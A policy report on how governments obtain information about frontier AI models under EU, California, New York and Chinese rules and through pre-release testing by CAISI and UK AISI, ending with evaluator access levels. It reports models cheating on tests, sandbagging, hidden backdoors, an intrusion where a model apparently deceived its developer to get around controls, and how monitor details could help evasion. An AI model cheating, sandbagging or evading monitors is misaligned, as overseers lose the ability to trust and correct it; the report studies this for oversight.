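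Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect the models and their hardware against theft and attack. The article sets no deadline for handing over test results and does not define "undue delay" in days.

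The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies those details. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. A developer that does not sign, such as Meta, has to persuade the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

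A signatory writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and the measures the company will take at each level. It must finalize the framework at least two weeks before placing its model on the market and give the AI Office a copy within five business days. It must also write a Model Report for each model before the model goes on the market. The report has to explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, describe the evaluations and safeguards, and include samples of the model's test outputs. Officials can use these samples to see whether a low score came from an incapable model or from a test run with too little effort.

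The Code also requires signatories to bring in independent external evaluators, except when a model is about as safe as one already assessed or when the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Commission has a weaker legal basis for demanding outside tests from a company that has not signed the Code, because Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention external evaluators and the accompanying recital refers to "internal or independent external testing". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has nevertheless described external testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

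Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved.

### The Commission's power to look for itself

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets it demand the files developers keep under Articles 53 and 55 and any other information it needs to judge compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because without reliable information, officials cannot tell whether a developer is meeting its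 obligations.

If the documents are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows it to request access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send queries to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

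The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out detailed rules on 20 July 2026. The Commission can ask for access to the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. This access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors did, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. With such logs, a company could study the questions and train its next model to answer them well.

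Under the same regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners or staff with AI companies, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it may count against some of the best-qualified people, since they usually gain experience with unreleased frontier models by working with the companies that make them.

It is unclear how early these powers apply. The regulation allows interim measures that keep a model off the market, so the Commission evidently expects to examine some models before release. But the act's exemption for research models may prevent the Commission from examining others until they go on the market. A company that refuses a valid request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

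### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up without sales would not have those duties, but it would still have to report incidents and publish basic information about its model.

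A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must review it at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the report must include routine details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, allows a company to put all this in its system card. The leading developers already published system cards, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory.

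In July 2025, legislators amended the bill to require developers to hire third-party evaluators, but they removed the requirement before the final vote, according to CSIS. A company may therefore state that it used none. Legislators also took assessments of internal use out of the public reports, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of those assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed it.

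Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. CounselStack shows that the state's Attorney General and the office may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government. The provision does not mention the summaries on internal use.

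The law forbids retaliation against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks and lets them sue. It mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. An engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice that a model is getting around its restrictions, so narrow eligibility could leave a useful witness unprotected.

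A large developer that fails to publish or report, or that makes a materially false statement about its compliance, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

### New York and China

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 in most respects. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. As in California, legislators dropped a requirement that developers hire outside evaluators. CSIS notes that the act also has no whistleblower protections. Illinois has gone further than both states by requiring independent audits.

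Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before releasing a service to the public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots. A technical document issued by the national cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024 set out how to do the assessment. Among other things, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable.

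Most of these 31 risks concern chatbot output, including political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. They have little to do with a model's ability to break into a hardened network. The rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without filing. China's rule has the strictest timing of the four, but it reveals less about the dangers that worry officials in Brussels and Sacramento.

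| | Who is covered | What they disclose | To whom | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, with Code of Practice for signatories | Developers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Technical file, safety framework, Model Report, serious incidents | AI Office; training-data summary to the public | File on request; Model Report before market placement; incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
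| California: SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, release report, internal-use summary, critical incidents | Public; Office of Emergency Services | At release; every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Safety framework, release report, internal-use summary, safety incidents | Public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | At release; every three months; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
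| China: Interim Measures | Public generative AI services that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and details of the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration | Before public launch | Suspension of the service, with fines under other laws |

### What officials have received so far

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to give it access to models voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. UK AISI, which has no statutory power to demand access to a model, had already tested Mythos directly.

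In late August, within a month of gaining its new powers, the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The Commission declined to name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

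The companies answered. In early November the AI Office was still analysing the replies when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had been filing incident reports as required but that the reports gave the Commission no overall view. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

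This is the best public evidence on how the EU's duties work, and it is mixed. Officials received the reports, noticed what was missing and could compel an answer. But three months after gaining its powers, the Commission still had to ask for a simple count. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, which would make it less reliant on what companies tell it.

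California has published less. Its Office of Emergency Services must issue anonymised, aggregated reports on critical safety incidents every year from 1 January 2027, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature. Until the first one appears, the public cannot tell from official figures how many incident reports the office has received.

In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assess SB 53 a year after its passage. They regard it mainly as a way to produce evidence. Regulating too early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions, and gives officials a role in verifying it. They call the law a "critical first step" and credit it with inspiring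 the laws in New York and Illinois.

But much of the verification system has yet to be built. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its network of evaluators and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They treat some basic questions as still open, such as which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incoming reports. The study's contributors know the subject well but are not detached from it. Since finishing the study, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

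Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is harsher on the law in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It objects that the law binds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check that they keep them, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie study is more hopeful about verification, but the unfinished work it lists largely supports ARI's objection.

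California's SB 53 may not have required a report of the Hugging Face intrusion, the most notorious frontier AI accident of the year, because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets that threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. No one is known to have been hurt in the intrusion, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves the category for models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, and lawyers could argue over whether the intrusion fits.

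Even when an incident clearly must be reported, the reporting period starts only after the company notices it. OpenAI took a week to discover the intrusion. If every regime had covered it, the company would have had to tell officials in New York within about ten days of the event, those in Brussels within 12 and those in California within 22. New York's shorter deadline is useful, but better monitoring inside the company would have saved more time than any of these rules.

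Developers have even longer to report a dangerous capability than an accident, because neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code sets a deadline that runs from the discovery. After OpenAI's finding about Astra in early August 2026, SB 53 required a public report only at release, four weeks later, and the EU's Code required a Model Report by the time the model went on the European market. A quarterly summary might have reached California's government in August, depending on the schedule.

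### Models in use inside the company

Officials learn least from these laws about internal deployment. The Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop and oversee other models, but officials receive it only when the model is about to go on sale. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries throughout the year but don't specify which facts about internal use to include. A company could describe its risk assessment in general terms without mentioning that a model now writes most of the code for its successor.

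In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of questions to fill this gap. They define an internally deployed model as one that carries out "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A model that customers can also buy still counts. Earlier definitions covered only models that outsiders could not use. The new definition is probably better, because a model on public sale can do just as much damage when it has access to the training systems.

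The questions fall under four headings:

- Capabilities: how the model compares with public ones, how it scores on benchmarks of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computation it uses.
- Usage: which tasks the model performs, and whether it works without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days.
- Safety mitigations: how the company monitors the model, and whether staff have tried to make it fool the monitors.
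- Governance: who has access, which uses the company forbids, and what it will do if the model behaves in a worrying way.

Because companies may resist such a long list, Charnock and colleagues pick four questions to start with. They ask which behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond; how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones; what safeguards are in place; and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how. The last is perhaps the most useful, because an official can compare the answers from quarter to quarter. If the proportion fell from 90 per cent to 30, the official would know that human experts were overseeing less of how the company builds its models. A steady figure would be less informative, since a tired reviewer can approve hundreds of changes without reading them properly, so it also matters how the changes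 are reviewed.

Some of this information is already public. Anthropic has disclosed that it spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for signs of misaligned behaviour before deploying it widely inside the company. An official who read this in a quarterly summary could ask why 24 hours was enough and what result would have stopped the deployment.

Companies have reason to be cautious about disclosing how they divide their computing power, because the details could reveal a new training run to competitors. If one company announced that it had moved a large share of its chips to automated research, others might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose giving such figures only to regulators or to trusted outsiders under a confidentiality agreement, or publishing the trend without the underlying numbers. This largely meets the commercial objection, provided officials can keep the figures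 secret.

Descriptions of safeguards are harder to share because an attacker could use them to get past the safeguards, and a misaligned model could learn from them how to avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between training that shapes a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe safely, and the monitors and classifiers that catch violations. They propose that companies publish only a general account of the monitors and classifiers and send the details to regulators through secure channels.

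Another objection is that disclosure may discourage companies from looking for problems. A safety team that must report every failed stress test has a reason to run fewer tests. Confidential reporting reduces the embarrassment, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator could still find the company's practices inadequate. A company might also point to a competitor's weaker rules as proof that its own are good enough. Asking every company the same questions would help counter the incentive to test less, because a blank answer on stress tests would stand out.

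Internal models change continuously, so there may be no launch date to tie a report to. Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. A section in the system card would be less work, but it would miss research systems that do not contribute to a particular release and models that the company never releases. Charnock and colleagues also favour a proposal to match the length of each report to the change in risk. After a quarter with little change, a company could largely reaffirm its previous report, though the company itself would still judge how much had changed.

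Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would find it hard to check any of these answers without access to the models and the surrounding systems. But they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because the written record could be used against them later. This argument is more convincing for outright lies than for omissions. A company that never measured how often its staff review a model's work can truthfully report that it has no figure, and Virkkunen observed that some companies do not know what their own agents have been doing.

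California may try to close part of this gap. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from experts he had convened in September. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts recommended that the state set baseline standards, widen incident reporting, and require independent safety testing during training and development as well as after deployment. The proposal would restore, in a stronger form, the outside evaluation that legislators removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

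## How do governments test models that are not yet released?

A government that does not want to rely on a developer's own test results can test the model itself, but before release only the developer can supply it. The European Commission has been able to demand access since August 2026. CAISI and UK AISI, which were testing unreleased models well before then, still depend on developers' consent. (By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

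### From the agreement to the report

Testing begins with an agreement between the institute and the developer. The first American agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to provide new models before and after public release so that the institute could measure their capabilities and look for risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as non-binding, meaning that either company could have stopped without breaking the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

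The developer then gives testers access to the model. Its safeguards are frequently reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, testers cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it is unable to or was trained not to. They test the model without safeguards to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, and with safeguards to learn what a criminal could do with an ordinary account.

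CAISI concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Cyber tests are the easiest to score. Testers typically build a simulated network, hide a string of text behind its defences and tell the model to retrieve it. If the model returns the right string, it has broken in. Software can check the string without a human judge, so testers can repeat the task hundreds of times.

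Testers cannot safely let a model attempt the equivalent in biology or chemistry. Instead, they ask it about the difficult steps in making a dangerous agent and have specialists assess the answers, or they compare how well novices plan the work with and without the model's help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a new set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

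Scale has run about 30 frontier models on DualChem, so testers can compare a new model's score with those of earlier models. A high score is evidence of a model's knowledge, but it does not show that a novice could follow the model's answers in a laboratory. Scale kept the questions private so that models could not learn them in training. The company also sells training data to AI developers, so the benchmark will stay useful only if Scale keeps the questions away from that part of its business.

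CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, but testers cannot ask every question in the open, because a list of the steps that most often defeat weapons makers would help anyone trying to build a weapon. The agreements of May 2026 therefore allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. CAISI's partners include the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons. NIST says that CAISI is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to run evaluations that protect both the developer's information and the test data owner's.

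After the tests, CAISI gives its findings to the developer, which decides what to change. NIST calls these changes "voluntary product improvements". Publishing the findings is optional. UK AISI published its report on GPT-6 Astra. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In late November its website still featured an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI can test a model with public weights without anyone's consent, but it gets access to an unreleased American model only on terms the developer has accepted.

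### CAISI's agreements since 2024

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the months after Executive Order 14110. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name, complaining of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The renamed centre was to look for backdoors in foreign models and resist what the administration considered excessive regulation abroad. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for national security risks, so the practical change for companies was probably smaller than the new name suggested.

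On 5 May 2026, about a month after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, and some were of unreleased advanced models. CAISI clearly had plenty of practice, but NIST's figure combines tests done before and after release. It also does not show how long each test took or how often CAISI finished early enough for the developer to act on the results.

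### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a testing scheme. They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

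The agencies' first task was to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners receive the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

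These provisions could give officials more time than the 30-day limit suggests. Officials have to test a model to find out whether it is covered, and the order sets no time limit for that stage. The 30 days also end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If partners received a model on 1 September and the public on 1 October, officials could have it from 2 August, 60 days before public release. But the order sets no minimum, so a company could offer three days and still be taking part.

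BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials had wanted to cut the 90 days in the May draft to 14. It notes one other important change, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Without that change, the Commerce Department, which has the most experience testing developers' unreleased models, would have had no formal part in designing the scheme.

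The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents agencies from using that section as the legal basis for such a requirement, but leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. Ten days after the signing, the administration used export controls to restrict access to Mythos. Such actions could affect whether companies volunteer their next models for testing. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how they affect companies' compliance.

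The scheme also gives the NSA wide discretion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. But they would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. The extra assessment would also take time, possibly out of the 30 days.

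The article also criticizes the order for lacking criteria for choosing trusted partners, and recommends that NIST publish some. This would be easier than adding an assessor, and it would matter to any power company or bank that wants early access and doesn't know how to qualify.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that two days later the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* added only that officials would meet companies on 4 August to discuss it.

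tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report citing Axios, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts can be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. It also pointed out that a company outside the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme it had not read.

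The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House planned to share the test methods and the criteria for which models are covered only with developers and researchers who needed them. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them. But this does not explain why the public cannot read the rules on how a company joins, how long officials keep a model or who else may see it. A White House official told Axios that an unclassified document would not necessarily be made public.

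In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless told Axios that the company had submitted Astra and that the process had been "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

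The administration had still not done so on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The article's full title calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system. This goes further than the text of the order, which lets a company release a model without approval. But a company may find it hard to refuse a government that can restrict its exports, and by October there was evidence that a request from Washington could be enough.

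### UK AISI and the dispute over access

UK AISI is a British government body set up in 2023. No statute gives it a right to see models, so it relies on what its director, Henry de Zoete, has called "trusted relationships" with developers. It gained access to unreleased models before the first American agreements. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in 2024 that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. In April 2024, the British and American governments agreed to develop safety tests together, and the American institute planned to consult its British counterpart when giving feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic.

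The British institute tests what a model can do and how far someone could misuse it (The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Much of its cyber work takes place in simulations, where testers can watch everything an agent does, including actions they did not ask for. It runs many of its tests on Inspect, software it released as open source in 2024, so other testers can use the same tools to try to reproduce a result, though they cannot use the test questions that the institute keeps private.

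UK AISI's access depended on goodwill, and the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it to approved partners on 1 September 2026. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He also confirmed that the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra before release.

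Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's summary of the story, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and two more GPT-6 models on 22 September.

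If that was the policy, it determined only who tested first, which would explain how UK AISI could still test Astra. But going second can still exclude the British institute. If the American review takes 30 days and the developer releases the model on the 31st, the institute has no time to test it before release. The developer then loses a second set of tests by a team with different methods, and British officials have less time to prepare defences.

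The US government reversed its policy within three weeks. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, and the next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute would be able to test the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (a Bloomberg story) reports that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

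Reports differ on whether the White House had asked or told the companies to hold the models back. No public document has set out the policy or guaranteed its reversal. UK AISI has regained its access but could lose it again if US policy changes.

### Money, people and time

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. If its funding stayed the same throughout the 20 months between its first agreements and May 2026, and all of it went to testing models, CAISI had about $400,000 for each of its 40 evaluations. If each employee costs $250,000, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computers or outside specialists. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer finds the tests useful or prefers CAISI to a stricter regulator.

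CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of getting it. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Other staff have left too. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny", and there is no public count of its testers or of how many hold security clearances. Background checks for clearances can take months, so an engineer who joins from an AI company with extensive knowledge of frontier models may still have to wait before joining a classified test.

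The NSA has far more cleared staff, but the government as a whole is short of people with the right skills. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme launched in December 2025. By June the programme had brought in only ten people, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources the agencies will have to develop the benchmark, and warns that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers. An agency without the money to test models thoroughly may also lack the money to protect those details.

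Testers may be shorter of time than of money, because extra funding cannot extend the testing period once the developer has set a release date. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 2 per cent of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With 100 attempts, the chance rises to 87 per cent. If each attempt takes a day and the tester can run ten at once, 100 attempts at this one kind of attack take ten days, a third of the maximum period under the order. Neither CAISI nor the White House has disclosed how long testers usually get.

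The White House has also been taking more control of CAISI. In October it planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that an official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but outsiders would have trouble detecting interference while the centre publishes nothing about the American models it tests.

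None of these changes needed a vote in Congress, because no statute established CAISI. It grew out of the rescinded Executive Order 14110, and the Trump administration has since renamed it twice and rewritten its tasks. A statute could fix its duties, protect its director and require it to publish. It could also give CAISI the right to demand a model, which no agreement has given it. Britain could pass a similar law for UK AISI, but if Washington gave an American company contrary instructions, the company would have to decide which government to obey.

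## How much access does an outside evaluator need?

An outside evaluator who tests an unreleased model usually sees only what the developer allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels of access with terms borrowed from software testing. An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access lets the evaluator inspect and alter everything inside the model. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built the model and uses it. Some evaluators can get this kind of information by interviewing the engineers who built the model.

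### From queries to staff interviews

An evaluator who can query a model through an interface can test whether the model, as supplied, carries out a given task, such as breaking into a simulated network. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure may reflect its safeguards instead. Queries also cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so testers will miss a backdoor that makes the model behave badly only when it sees a particular phrase, unless they happen to enter that phrase.

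Testing a version without safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, removes some of this doubt. If this version completes 30 of 50 hacking tasks and the version with safeguards completes two, the safeguards block most of the hacking tasks the model can do. The comparison does not show how long the safeguards would withstand a determined attacker, or whether the model deliberately underperformed.

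Testers can learn more if they also see the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which developers often hide from customers. It may show that the model gave up, misunderstood the task or found a shortcut. For its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without guardrails) and the raw reasoning. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and its measurement depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. A tester who saw only the final answers might have counted some of the attempts as successes. But the reasoning may be misleading, since a model's account of its decisions does not always match the process that produced them.

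Evaluators with fine-tuning access can train the model further on their own examples, which may bring out an ability that refusal training had only hidden. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. These tests matter most when a model's weights might leak or customers will be able to fine-tune it. If an evaluator trains a model on detailed laboratory protocols, it can be unclear whether the model already had the ability or learned it from that training.

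A model's internals are its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Evaluators with full access can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change would affect the output. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. A tester limited to queries can only collect conversations and see whether the chatbot panders in them. With access to the activations, a tester can also try to train a classifier to tell from them whether a user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the chatbot is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics.

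Methods that use a model's internals are still immature. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The researchers explored several promising internal methods only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Success under those conditions is weak evidence that the methods would have worked in a real test.

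An evaluator with access to training data, documents and staff can learn why a model behaves as it does and what the developer did about it. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, for example, relied on internal tests of AI research, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used its models. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with the company, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. No one could have obtained the survey results by querying a model. But company documents are unlikely to mention a danger that nobody at the company thought to look for.

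An evaluator can have one of the deeper forms of access without the simplest, which is being able to query the model. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, but they could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They were also limited to seven questions agreed in advance.

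### The argument against relying on queries

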